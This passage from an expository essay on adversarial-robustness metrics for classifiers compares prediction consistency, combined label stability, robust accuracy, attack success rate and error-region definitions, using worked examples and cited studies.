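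The same reasoning applies to any connected input space, meaning one that cannot be split into two disjoint, nonempty open sets. If h is locally constant, the inputs labelled "cat" form an open set, and so do all the other inputs. One of the two sets must then be empty.

Digital images have only whole-number colour values, so they do not form a connected space in this sense, but the blending argument still applies to them for a fixed radius. With a radius of 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 per move, and two images differ by at most 255 in any value, so 32 moves are enough to turn any CIFAR-10 image into any other.

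### Asking for consistency only near data

We can therefore require consistency only at some inputs, and the natural choice is inputs that occur in real data. Most images on the path from a photo of a cat to a photo of a dog are blends that no camera would produce. A classifier can change its label among these blends and still be consistent around every real photo, if the classes are far enough apart.

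Photographs of different classes must be more than 2ε apart for a classifier to be both correct and consistent within ε of every photograph. If a cat and a dog photograph were 2ε apart or less, the image halfway between them would be within ε of both and would have to receive both labels. If the gap is larger than 2ε, a classifier that gives every image the label of the nearest photograph meets both conditions, because an image within ε of a cat photograph is more than ε from every photograph of another class. With ε = 8/255, photographs of different classes must differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value. The argument from local to global constancy does not rule out such a gap, but whether real classes have one depends on the data.

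Izza and Marques-Silva argue that checking robustness only on data points is not enough. Their simplest example is a classifier with one numerical feature, trained on five points, that predicts class 0 below about 0.6946 and class 1 above it. The nearest training point is 0.7, so the classifier is locally robust at every training point for any ε below about 0.0054. But at the boundary it is not locally robust for any positive ε. They prove that every non-constant classifier with real-valued features has such a point, and they object to evaluations, including those in VNN-COMP, that check only a sample of inputs. They argue that a classifier fails such an evaluation if the sample includes one of these points and wrongly passes if it doesn't.

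They also tested the claim on five image networks. Their program used two copies of each network to search for two inputs within ε of each other that received different labels. It found such a pair for three of the networks, even at ε = 0.001, and ran out of time on the other two.

The theorem is correct, but it refutes a stronger claim than local robustness. A proof that the one-feature classifier is constant within 0.005 of 0.7 remains valid whatever happens at 0.6946, but no number of such proofs would show that the classifier is robust at all inputs. The search for pairs has a similar limit, because it can use any two inputs and so can succeed with images unlike anything the network would ever receive.

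Izza and Marques-Silva address the objection that only realistic inputs matter. They argue that evaluators must infer the distribution of realistic inputs from a tiny fraction of the input space, and that an unlikely input is still possible. They add that verifiers treat every point inside the ball as possible, realistic or not, so it is inconsistent to consider the distribution only when choosing the centre. These are sound reasons for caution about what a sample can guarantee, but the measured share of consistent inputs is still a meaningful estimate for inputs from the same source. In 2023, Izza and Marques-Silva called efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile", but the 2025 version of *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* says only that such efforts "can be ineffective".

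### Changes that do not reach the boundary

Comparing class labels also discards most of what a classifier computes. Suppose a detector of manipulated videos gives the class "fake" a probability of 0.99, and a perturbation lowers it to 0.51. The label is still "fake", so the prediction counts as consistent. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the label changes and the prediction counts as inconsistent, although the drop is 24 times smaller. This matters if someone uses the probabilities, for example to decide which videos a person should inspect first.

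Lyu, Jin and Das (2024), in *Is it the model or the metric*, propose a measure called the robust ratio for such changes. Let ŷ be the predicted class. An input passes if

|P(ŷ | x + δ) − P(ŷ | x)| ≤ b for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

where b is the largest acceptable change in probability. The robust ratio is the share of inputs that pass. Like consistency, it does not require y.

Lyu and colleagues compared three detectors of manipulated faces on 7,680 images and a small set of videos, using three standard attacks. The detectors had similar robust accuracy, but their robust ratios differed depending on the tolerance, which ranged from 0 to 0.2. This supports the view that label comparisons hide differences between models, but the evidence is limited because the study was short and the attacks produced only some of the perturbations covered by "every δ".

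A constant classifier with fixed probabilities also has a perfect robust ratio, so the measure shares the main weakness of consistency. The robust ratio also depends on how a network scales its probabilities, which are usually computed from the class scores. If a developer first divides all the scores by a large constant, the highest score stays the highest, so no prediction changes. But all the probabilities move towards 1/K and barely vary between inputs, which raises the robust ratio towards 100%.

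A useful classifier can satisfy a limit on changes in probability everywhere, unlike a limit on changes in label. On a path of 32 moves from a cat to a dog, the probability of "cat" can fall from 1 to 0 in steps of about 0.03. Katz and colleagues use this idea to define global robustness through scores. Izza and Marques-Silva object that the predicted class can still change when the scores differ only slightly, and on this path it must change at least once.

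## Combined label stability and its relation to the other two measures

Combined label stability is the share of inputs for which

h(x) = h(x') = y,

so the classifier must be right about the nominal input and give the same answer after the perturbation. The word "combined" matters, because "label stability" alone can mean plain prediction consistency. Two correct predictions are always identical, so an evaluator only has to count the inputs that the classifier gets right both times. For classifiers A and B, which had the same clean accuracy and the same perturbed accuracy, this count was 80 and 72 out of 100. The classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" scores only 10%.

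Combined label stability has the same three forms as the other two measures. With a single perturbed version of each input, it is (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ') = yᵢ]. The average form is (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] · P(h(x') = yᵢ), so an input that the classifier gets wrong before perturbation contributes nothing, even if all its perturbed versions are classified correctly. The worst-case form counts an input only if h(xᵢ) = h(x') = yᵢ for every x' in the neighbourhood.

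### Five cells

Suppose an evaluator perturbs each of 100 test images once and sorts the images by the classifier's predictions before and after.

| Cell | Nominal input | Perturbed input | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | right | 70 |
| b | right | wrong | 12 |
| c | wrong | right | 4 |
| d | wrong | the same wrong class | 9 |
| e | wrong | another wrong class | 5 |

If each letter stands for the share of images in its cell, then

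- clean accuracy = a + b = 82%
- perturbed accuracy = a + c = 74%
- prediction consistency = a + d = 79%
- combined label stability = a = 70%

Combined label stability cannot exceed clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy or consistency, because each of these equals a plus a share that cannot be negative. For clean accuracy, that share is the correct predictions that the perturbation breaks. For perturbed accuracy, it is the wrong predictions that the perturbation happens to correct, and for consistency, it is the wrong predictions that stay the same.

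Clean and perturbed accuracy differ by b − c, and the share of predictions that change is b + c + e. Therefore

|clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy| = |b − c| ≤ b + c + e = 1 − consistency.

Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions that change, so high consistency limits how far it can fall. However, a small change in accuracy doesn't imply high consistency, because new errors and corrections can cancel out. In the example, the two accuracies differ by 8 points, while 21% of the predictions change.

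A paper that reports clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and consistency has nearly reported combined label stability as well. The three rates add up to 3a + b + c + d, which is 1 + 2a − e because the five shares sum to 1. Rearranged, this gives

a = (clean accuracy + perturbed accuracy + consistency − 1 + e) / 2.

With only two classes, e is zero, because each input has only one wrong class, and the three rates determine a exactly. With more classes, they limit a to a range. If clean accuracy is 82%, perturbed accuracy is 74% and consistency is 79%, a is at least 67.5%, the value for e = 0, and at most 74%, the smallest of the three rates. With the two accuracies alone, the range is wider, from 56% to 74%. Clean accuracy and consistency alone give a ≥ 82% − (100% − 79%) = 61%, which is useful when labels are scarce.

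### Attack success rate

The attack success rate, in its stricter sense, is the share of initially correct predictions that the perturbation turns into errors. It equals b / (a + b), or 12/82 = 14.6% in the example. The remaining 70 of the 82 predictions survive, so

combined label stability = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

or 0.82 × 0.854 = 0.70.

Combined label stability is a product, so the score alone doesn't separate errors on nominal inputs from errors caused by perturbation. A classifier could score 70% by labeling 70% of the nominal inputs correctly and never changing its answer, or by labeling all of them correctly and getting 30% wrong under perturbation. Reporting clean accuracy beside the score distinguishes these cases.

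The attack success rate leaves out more information when reported alone, because its denominator depends on the classifier. Suppose another classifier gets only the 50 easiest images right, and the perturbation makes five of these predictions wrong. Its attack success rate is 10%, better than 14.6%, but it is right both before and after the perturbation on only 45 images instead of 70. The "cat" classifier has an attack success rate of zero. Combined label stability always divides by the size of the whole test set, so it compares classifiers of different accuracy more fairly.

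The identity can also recover a cell that a paper does not report. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, tested a language model that labels medical articles by type, such as "case report" or "randomised controlled trial". An article can have several labels. In the hardest test, they replaced every medical term that their software found with a different one of the same kind, such as colorectal cancer with bladder cancer. They also deleted, inserted and swapped random words. These changes should not alter the study type. On 33,205 test articles, the original model found 65.8% of the recorded labels before the changes and 51.3% after, and its attack success rate was 25.41%.

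The model therefore found and then lost about 16.7% of all labels (0.2541 × 65.8%). But the share it found fell by only 14.5 percentage points, so it must have found about 2.2% of labels only in the altered text. It found about 49.1% both times, which corresponds to combined label stability. Ming and colleagues count only lost labels as successes, so wrong labels that the model newly added do not affect their success rate.

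### Robust accuracy already includes the first prediction

In the worst-case form, robust accuracy and combined label stability are equal because x belongs to its own neighbourhood N(x). If x counts towards robust accuracy, then h(x') = y for every x' in N(x), including x itself, so h(x) = y and x also counts towards combined label stability. The converse holds because combined label stability requires h(x') = y for every x' in N(x).

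Exactly the same inputs therefore satisfy both conditions, so the two shares are equal on any test set or distribution. The proof holds for any norm, radius and type of classifier.

Cell c is empty in the worst case, because an error on x itself already counts as a failure. So the absolute drop from clean to robust accuracy equals b, and the relative drop equals the attack success rate. The CIFAR-10 network for which Salvatore and colleagues found 0% robust accuracy therefore has an attack success rate of 100%.

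Worst-case consistency remains a different measure, because it also counts inputs that keep the same wrong label throughout their neighbourhood.

An estimate of robust accuracy should count an image x as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong before any attack. An attack on such an image may return an altered version that the classifier gets right. A program that checks only the returned version would then record a success, and its result would no longer estimate the worst case.

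### Where the two measures separate again

The proof fails whenever x is not among the inputs that the classifier must get right. With a single noisy copy of each image, perturbed accuracy depends only on the copy, which is why it is 74% in the five-cell example while combined label stability is 70%. The gap is always c, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong before perturbation and right after it, so it cannot exceed the clean error rate.

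Worst-case accuracy over several perturbed copies can still differ from combined label stability if the copies don't include the original. ImageNet-C, for example, has 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, none of which is the clean photograph. A network could misclassify the clean photograph and get all 75 corrupted versions right. This is unlikely, but worst-case accuracy would count it as a success. Adding the clean photograph to the set makes the two measures equal.

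Definitions that tolerate some failures can pass an input that the classifier itself mislabels. Some researchers prefer such definitions because they consider worst-case robustness too strict. Suppose an input passes when at least a share 1 − τ of its random perturbed versions receive the correct label y, where τ is the tolerated share of failures. With τ = 10%, a photograph passes if the network labels 45 of its 50 variants correctly, even if it mislabels the original. That photograph would fail the combined test, which also requires h(x) = y.

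Including the original x among the variants guarantees that the two tests agree only if τ < 1/m, where m is the number of versions including x. With 51 versions, for example, one error is 1/51 of the total, or about 2%. If τ is below that, no version may be misclassified, so the original must be classified correctly. Otherwise, the one tolerated error may be the original. With continuous random noise, the chance of drawing x exactly is zero, so for any positive τ the classifier could be wrong on a tiny region around x and still pass.

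When τ is below one half, an input that passes the tolerant tests for both accuracy and consistency must be correctly classified before perturbation, although neither test alone guarantees this. Passing both means that at least a share 1 − τ of the versions receive the label y and at least a share 1 − τ receive h(x). Each group contains more than half of the versions, so the two must overlap. Any version in both groups receives a label equal to both y and h(x), so h(x) = y.

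### Astuteness

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, arrived at the combined measure by adding correctness to consistency. They define robustness at radius r as the share of inputs whose robustness radius is at least r, which involves only the classifier's predictions. They then define astuteness as

P( robustness radius of h at x ≥ r and h(x) = y ),

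where P is the probability over labelled examples (x, y) drawn from the data distribution. A robustness radius of at least r means that no input closer than r receives a different label. Astuteness is therefore robust accuracy over all points at a distance less than r. The usual definition of a ball also includes the points at distance exactly r, but this is the only difference.

Wang and colleagues argue that astuteness is the more appropriate measure when both robustness and accuracy matter. They acknowledge that it is harder to measure than accuracy, which needs only a test set, because it requires a proven lower bound on each input's robustness radius. In their experiments, they approximated astuteness by testing how well classifiers resisted standard attacks.

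Their main results concern nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input using the training examples closest to it, and show how far accuracy and astuteness can diverge. Suppose that an example anywhere in the input space has label 1 with probability 95% and label 0 with probability 5%. The best possible classifier always predicts 1. Its accuracy is 95%, and its astuteness is also 95% at every radius because its prediction never changes.

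A classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example does almost as well on accuracy. As the training set grows, its accuracy approaches

1 − 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 90.5%.

Its loss in accuracy is 4.5 points, but its astuteness approaches zero at every positive radius as the training set grows. With enough training data, any given input lies very close to both an example labelled 0 and an example labelled 1, so a tiny perturbation can change the answer.

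Wang and colleagues prove that the robustness radius shrinks to zero in such regions for any fixed number k of neighbours that vote on the label. If k grows fast enough with the training set, the robust regions approach those of the best possible classifier. But they consider the required k too high for practical use and instead propose removing some training examples so that the remaining examples with different labels are far apart.

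### Natural error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from errors instead of successes. They introduced TRADES, a training method based on splitting the worst-case error into two parts. They explain the split for two classes, with labels −1 and +1. The network computes a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its prediction, so the prediction is right when f(x) and y have the same sign. For a random labelled example (X, Y), they define three quantities:

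- **Natural error:** the probability that f(X)Y ≤ 0, meaning that the classifier gets X wrong.
- **Boundary error:** the probability that f(X)Y > 0 but f(X)f(X') ≤ 0 for some X' within ε of X. The classifier gets X right, but a small perturbation reaches the decision boundary.
- **Robust error:** the probability that f(X')Y ≤ 0 for some X' within ε of X.

The decomposition is

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

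Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error because every input that counts towards it is either misclassified from the start or classified correctly at first and breakable, never both. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, natural error is one minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is the worst-case form of cell b. The equation is therefore equivalent to writing robust accuracy as clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. The only difference is that boundary error divides the number of broken predictions by the number of all inputs, whereas the attack success rate divides it by the number of inputs classified correctly at first.

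For a single perturbation, the error rate after perturbation equals the natural error plus the share of predictions that broke, minus the lucky corrections. In the five-cell example, this is 18% + 12% − 4% = 26%. The complement of combined label stability is 30%, which is the natural error plus the broken predictions, with nothing subtracted.

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that reducing one part of the error can increase the other. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into strips of width ε whose true labels alternate between −1 and +1, so ε = 0.1 gives ten strips. They compare a classifier that labels every strip correctly with one that always predicts +1. The last row of the table adds worst-case consistency.

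| | Right on every strip | Always +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |
| Robust accuracy = combined label stability | 0 | 1/2 |
| Worst-case consistency | 0 | 1 |

The classifier with no natural errors has the worst possible robust error, because every input is within ε of a strip with the other label. The constant classifier, which ignores its input, has the lowest robust error possible here. This case is extreme because the true label also changes within ε. The perfectly accurate classifier labels every perturbed input correctly, but robust error still counts it as wrong.

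It is easy to leave out the condition that the classifier must label X correctly before any perturbation. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a related training method, gives the same decomposition but describes the boundary risk as the probability that some point in the ball around X receives a different label from X. This probability equals one minus worst-case consistency and includes inputs that the classifier already got wrong. Suppose that a classifier gets 82 of 100 images right, and that 30 of these, as well as 10 of the 18 wrong ones, have a neighbour with a different label. The robust error is 18% + 30% = 48%. With the looser definition, the boundary risk is 40% and the sum is 58%, because the 10 wrong images are counted twice. This sum is still an upper bound on robust error, but it no longer equals it.

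The training objective of TRADES may have encouraged the confusion. It replaces error counts with smooth losses and minimises

E[ φ(f(X)Y) + max over X' of φ(f(X)f(X')/λ) ],

where φ is a loss that is large when its argument is negative, and λ controls the balance between the two terms. The term φ(f(X)Y) rewards accuracy. The other term compares f(X) with f(X') and does not contain Y, so it penalises unstable predictions whether or not they are correct. This is legitimate for training, since Zhang and colleagues only need the term to be an upper bound on boundary error. But an evaluator who used the same comparison to measure boundary error would overestimate it.

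### Same names, different fractions

Astuteness and robust error have fixed definitions, but papers and software libraries use different numerators and denominators for terms such as "adversarial accuracy", "fooling rate" and "attack success rate". The same predictions can therefore produce quite different scores.

Holistic AI's *Metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source library, defines adversarial accuracy as the number of inputs classified correctly both before and after perturbation, divided by the number classified correctly before it. This is one minus the attack success rate, or 70/82 = 85.4% in the five-cell example. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification* adds that the true labels are optional and that, without them, the function compares the two sets of predictions directly. It should then return plain consistency,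 79%, still under the name adversarial accuracy.

*Evaluation Metrics*, from the documentation of another robustness library, HEART, gives the two denominators different names. "Robust" performance is measured on all samples after the attack, so robust accuracy in the example is 74%. "Adversarial" performance is measured only on the samples the model got right without an attack, which gives 85.4%. This distinction is useful but not a general convention. Other papers use "adversarial accuracy" for the share of all perturbed inputs that the classifier gets right. The meaning of "robust accuracy" also varies. Ming and colleagues use it for the F1 score on perturbed data, which is an average of precision and recall, not an accuracy.

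The attack success rate looks simpler. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines it as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. But the result depends on what counts as a success and as an attempt:

| Success | Attempts | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A right prediction becomes wrong | Images right at first | 12/82 = 14.6% |
| A right prediction becomes wrong | All images | 12/100 = 12% |
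| The prediction changes | All images | 21/100 = 21% |
| The perturbed prediction is wrong | All images | 26/100 = 26% |

Ming and colleagues use the definition in the top row. The definition in the bottom row is one minus perturbed accuracy, so it includes 14 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations.attack_evaluation* takes the true labels and the predictions on the perturbed inputs, but not the predictions on the originals. Its misclassification rate therefore cannot exclude those 14 images and comes to 26%.

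Software documentation does not always resolve the ambiguity. The *art.utils* page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, lists a function called compute_success. The function takes the classifier, the clean samples, their correct labels and the adversarial samples, which would be enough to compute any rate in the table. The page describes the output as "Percentage of successful adversarial samples" but does not define success or the denominator. A paper that reports this percentage should therefore state which inputs it covers.

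*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) defines the fooling rate as the number of correct predictions on clean images divided by the number on perturbed images, which gives 82/74 = 1.11. This is not the share of inputs that were fooled. It equals 1 when accuracy stays the same, grows without limit as perturbed accuracy approaches zero, and is undefined for a network with 0% robust accuracy. The paper also lists the inverse ratio, 74/82 = 90.2%, as the retention rate. This is higher than the share of correct predictions the classifier actually retains, 70/82 = 85.4%, because four of the 74 were wrong on the clean images.

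The same four images affect every measure based on the ratio of the two accuracies. In *BRUCE*, a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, Rehman and Shafique (2026) measure predictive degradation as one minus perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy. In terms of the cells, this is

(b − c) / (a + b) = attack success rate − c / (a + b),

or 14.6% − 4.9% = 9.8% after rounding. The ratio therefore understates how many correct answers the perturbation breaks whenever it also corrects some wrong ones.

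Rehman and Shafique add a separate term for answers that were right on the clean image and wrong on the perturbed one. They sort these failures into categories, such as misread text or faulty spatial reasoning, and multiply each category's share by a severity weight. The shares are fractions of the failures, not of all answers, so if every category had the same weight, the term would have the same value whether the perturbation caused one failure or fifty. The term describes what kinds of failures occurred, but readers still need the count in cell b to know how many there were.

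## When a perturbation changes the true label

Perturbed accuracy, robust accuracy and combined label stability all compare the prediction on x' with y, the recorded label of the original input. This comparison is fair only if x' still belongs to the same class as the original. In the example of strips with alternating labels, x' often belonged to a different class, so a classifier that classified every point correctly had a robust error of 100%.

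The error-region measure instead compares the prediction with c(x'), the true label of the perturbed input. A perturbation succeeds if h(x') ≠ c(x'), so the accurate classifier in the strips example has no errors. Diochnos and colleagues recommend this measure as the default. The measure is named after the error region, the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong. An attacker tries to reach this region by making a small change to an ordinary input.

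### Risk and robustness under four definitions

Diochnos and colleagues name the definitions that follow from their three comparisons and describe a stricter fourth one:

| Definition | The attacker succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Error region | h(x') ≠ c(x') |
| Corrupted instance | h(x') ≠ c(x) |
| Prediction change | h(x') ≠ h(x) |
| Strong | h(x') ≠ c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x') |

They attribute the strong definition to Suggala and others, who also subtract the classifier's errors on unperturbed inputs. With only two classes, h(x') can differ from both c(x) and c(x') only if those labels are the same, so the strong definition excludes every perturbation that changes the true label. With more classes it can include one, for example if someone edits a photo of a cat to show a dog and the classifier labels it "frog".

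Each definition leads to two numbers. The risk at radius r is the probability that a random input has at least one successful perturbation within distance r. The robustness is the average distance from an input to its nearest successful perturbation. For the error-region definition, these are

risk = P( h(x') ≠ c(x') for some x' within r of x )

robustness = E[ distance from x to the nearest x' with h(x') ≠ c(x') ].

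At r = 0 the only candidate is x itself, so error-region risk and corrupted-instance risk both equal the ordinary error rate, while prediction-change risk is zero. A classifier that is right about every possible input has zero error-region risk at every radius and infinite robustness under that definition, because there are no misclassified inputs. The same classifier can have high prediction-change and corrupted-instance risk, since its prediction changes wherever the true label does.

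### When the definitions agree

The error-region, corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions give the same result at an input x under two assumptions:

- **Initial correctness:** h(x) = c(x).
- **Constant truth:** c(x') = c(x) for every x' in the neighbourhood of x.

To prove this, take any x' in the neighbourhood. The true label is constant there, so c(x') = c(x), and h(x') ≠ c(x') exactly when h(x') ≠ c(x). The classifier is correct at x, so h(x) = c(x), and h(x') ≠ c(x) exactly when h(x') ≠ h(x). The same perturbations therefore succeed under all three definitions.

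If a classifier gets x wrong, h(x) differs from c(x), so the prediction-change definition can disagree with the other two. For example, a classifier that predicts "dog" throughout the neighbourhood of a cat photograph is robust under the prediction-change definition but not under the others. The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions still agree wherever the true label is constant, because c(x') equals c(x) there. This agreement justifies using robust accuracy, which depends only on recorded labels, in place of an error-region measure.

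Without constant truth, we can't replace c(x') with c(x). Suppose the allowed neighbourhood of a cat photograph includes an image x' that really shows a dog, and the classifier labels the original correctly. If it labels x' "dog", it is right, but this counts as a successful attack under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions. If it labels x' "cat", it is wrong, but this doesn't count as a successful attack under either definition. A classifier therefore can't have perfect robust accuracy at this radius and also label every image correctly.

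### A rule with too many conditions

Nobody can evaluate c on every possible photograph, so Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on a task where a simple rule determines the true label. Each input is a string of n bits, all strings are equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The true label is 1 if certain bits, such as bits 1, 5 and 8, are all 1, and 0 otherwise. This kind of rule is called a monotone conjunction. The classifier h is also a monotone conjunction, but it may use different bits. The number of bits used is |c| for the true rule and |h| for the classifier.

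The prediction-change robustness of such a classifier is easy to work out. Usually some of its |h| bits are 0, so it outputs 0, and an attacker must set all of these bits to 1 to change the output. On average, |h|/2 of the bits are 0. With probability 2^(−|h|), all of them are already 1, and flipping any one of them is enough. Therefore

prediction-change robustness = |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|).

A perfect classifier on ten-bit inputs scores 5 + 1/1,024, or about 5.001 bits. Its corrupted-instance robustness is the same because h(x) = c(x) everywhere, but its error-region robustness is infinite.

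Suppose the true rule has four bits and the classifier has 20. Prediction-change robustness rises to about 10 bits, twice the score of the perfect classifier. But Diochnos and colleagues prove that the error-region robustness of an imperfect classifier is at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|), which is 5 here. The exact value is even lower if the classifier's 20 bits include the four correct ones, because the attacker only has to set the zeros among those four to 1, which takes two flips on average. The true label is then 1, but the classifier almost always still outputs 0, because at least one of its 16 unnecessary bits is 0.

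| | Perfect classifier, 10 bits | 20 bits, of which 4 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0% | 6.25% |
| Prediction-change robustness | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Corrupted-instance robustness | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Error-region robustness | infinite | 2.0 |

The 20-bit classifier scores well on prediction change for much the same reason as a constant classifier. It outputs 1 for only about one input in a million, so its output rarely changes, even when the true label does.

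This can happen with a standard learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues tested FIND-S, which starts with a rule containing every bit and removes a bit whenever a training example with the label 1 has a 0 in that position. They used 7,232 training examples, each a string of 100 bits. If the true rule has 20 or more bits, at most about one string in a million has the label 1, so the training set almost never contains one and the learned rule keeps all 100 bits. The learned rule's error rate is below 0.01%, and its prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness are both about 50 bits. But its error-region robustness is about half the number of bits in the true rule, or roughly 10 bits for a 20-bit rule.

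The gap depends on both the classifier and the task. A second algorithm, which here learned rules of at most eight bits, gave similar results under all three definitions when the true rule had 20 bits or more.

Infinite error-region robustness also requires a classifier with no errors. For uniformly random n-bit strings, Diochnos and colleagues show that any classifier with a 1% error rate, on any task, has an error-region robustness of at most about 1.17√n bits. With n = 10,000, that is 117 bits, or just over 1% of the string. They point out that such bounds hold for specific distributions and do not cover images or speech.

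### Perturbed digits that people read differently

An invariance-based adversarial example is a perturbed input whose true label has changed although the classifier's prediction has not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied how such examples arise. A constant classifier is the extreme case because its prediction never changes.

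They also constructed an accurate classifier with this weakness. Its task is to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. It is right on nearly 100% of test points. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and scale up its ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere. This changes the true class but not the prediction, because the coordinates the classifier uses stay the same. For a typical point, the required perturbation has a length of about 0.70. If the attacker instead moves the point around the inner sphere, neither the true class nor the prediction changes. A test restricted to perturbations that preserve the true class would therefore reveal no fault in the classifier at these points.

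For images, someone has to decide whether the true label has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues showed 40 people a mixture of ordinary and perturbed handwritten digits from MNIST. A year later, the same five researchers extended the work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which describes how their program makes such images. The program starts with a digit, such as an 8, and searches the training images of other digits for the one that comes closest to it after a small rotation or shift. It then changes the 8 to look more like that image, within the allowed distance. In one example, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

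Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if more than 70% of the people labeling the image agreed on a label other than the original. They did not use a classifier at this stage. They also made some images by hand.

| Perturbation | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| L0 norm | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

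They then gave the images to a network with certified robustness. For 87% of the MNIST test images, a proof, called a certificate, guaranteed that the network would give the recorded label to every image within ε = 0.4. On the perturbed images at this radius, the network agreed with people on 60% of those made by the program and only 12% of those the researchers made by hand.

The certificates were correct. The network agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images, as would a network that always kept the original label, because people relabelled the other 88%. But under the error-region definition, each disagreement is an error. If the handmade images are typical, at most 12% of digits have a neighbourhood in which the network makes no such error, compared with a certified robust accuracy of 87%.

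A radius of 0.4 is very large, however. Pixel values in MNIST run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6. With ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. The usual radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is only about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust at large radii. They predict the same problem on other tasks once networks become comparably robust on them. They also report that even MNIST networks trained for radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended networks were.

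Choosing a better radius doesn't fully solve the problem. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of x. If the radius ε is smaller than ε*(x), the original label stays correct, but the test misses larger perturbations that also preserve it. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird recognisable, so a radius that includes the noisy image also includes the pineapple.

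Under an ideal distance, every image of a goldfinch would be closer to x than any image of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone who had it could classify an image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

### Do true labels change within the usual radius?

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) examined the issue at commonly used radii. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs with a certificate that the classifier assigns the label y to the whole neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun object that this checks whether the prediction is constant and correct at the centre, but not whether it is correct for the neighbours. They therefore also require h(x') = y' for every labelled example (x', y') that could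 occur within ε of x. An input passes only if it meets both the corrupted-instance and the error-region standards.

No certificate covers the added condition, because it depends on the neighbours' true labels. Zhang and Sun estimated it by sampling a large number of neighbours of each input and checking whether the classifier labelled all of them correctly. They used two image datasets and two artificial datasets, Moons and Chan, which each have two classes and two numerical features.

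| Dataset | ε (L-infinity) | Constant and correct at the centre | Also correct for the sampled neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.12% | 54.26% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 73.78% | 41.66% |
| Moons | 0.15 | 84.24% | below 0.00001% |
| Chan | 0.15 | 32.35% | below 0.00001% |

The stricter figure depends on the sample size because each additional neighbour is another chance to find an error. A larger sample can therefore turn a pass into a failure, but never the reverse. The Bayes error of Moons, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on it, is 8.54%. If every neighbour of an input independently had that chance of a wrong prediction, the probability of getting 200 of them right would be 0.9146^200, or about 2 in 100 million. This is only a rough illustration, since real errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, but it shows how the stricter figure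 can fall almost to zero. The values for the image datasets are likewise upper estimates that a larger sample might lower.

The stricter figure for CIFAR-10 reflects both images that were ambiguous from the start and images that have a neighbour of another class, so it does not show that a change of 2/255 turns cats into dogs on about 6% of images. Zhang and Sun do not assume that each input has a single true label. Their opening example is a photograph that looks like a cat but might show the back of a dog. If both labels are possible, no classifier can be right about both, and the image fails the stricter test before anyone perturbs it. They note that more than a third of CIFAR-10 images did not get a fixed label from human annotators. The radius for FashionMNIST is also about 13 times as large as for CIFAR-10, which may explain part of FashionMNIST's much larger fall.

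Zhang and Sun also calculated an upper limit on the certified robust accuracy of any classifier, using only the standard condition. They obtained 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with a best published result of 62.84% in 2023. The limit depends on an estimate of how the images of each class are distributed, which they made by kernel density estimation. This method spreads each observed image into a small cloud of probability and adds the clouds together. It is rough in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the spreading can make classes overlap that do not overlap in the data.

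Yang and others reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2020. They measured distances between images in common datasets and found that images of different classes are farther apart than the usual ε. This means that no image of another class in these datasets is within ε of x, so the datasets contain no direct counterexample to giving the perturbed image the same label as x. Zhang and Sun reply to the argument that real datasets are well separated by saying that photography and compression lose information, and that some uncertainty about labels therefore always remains.

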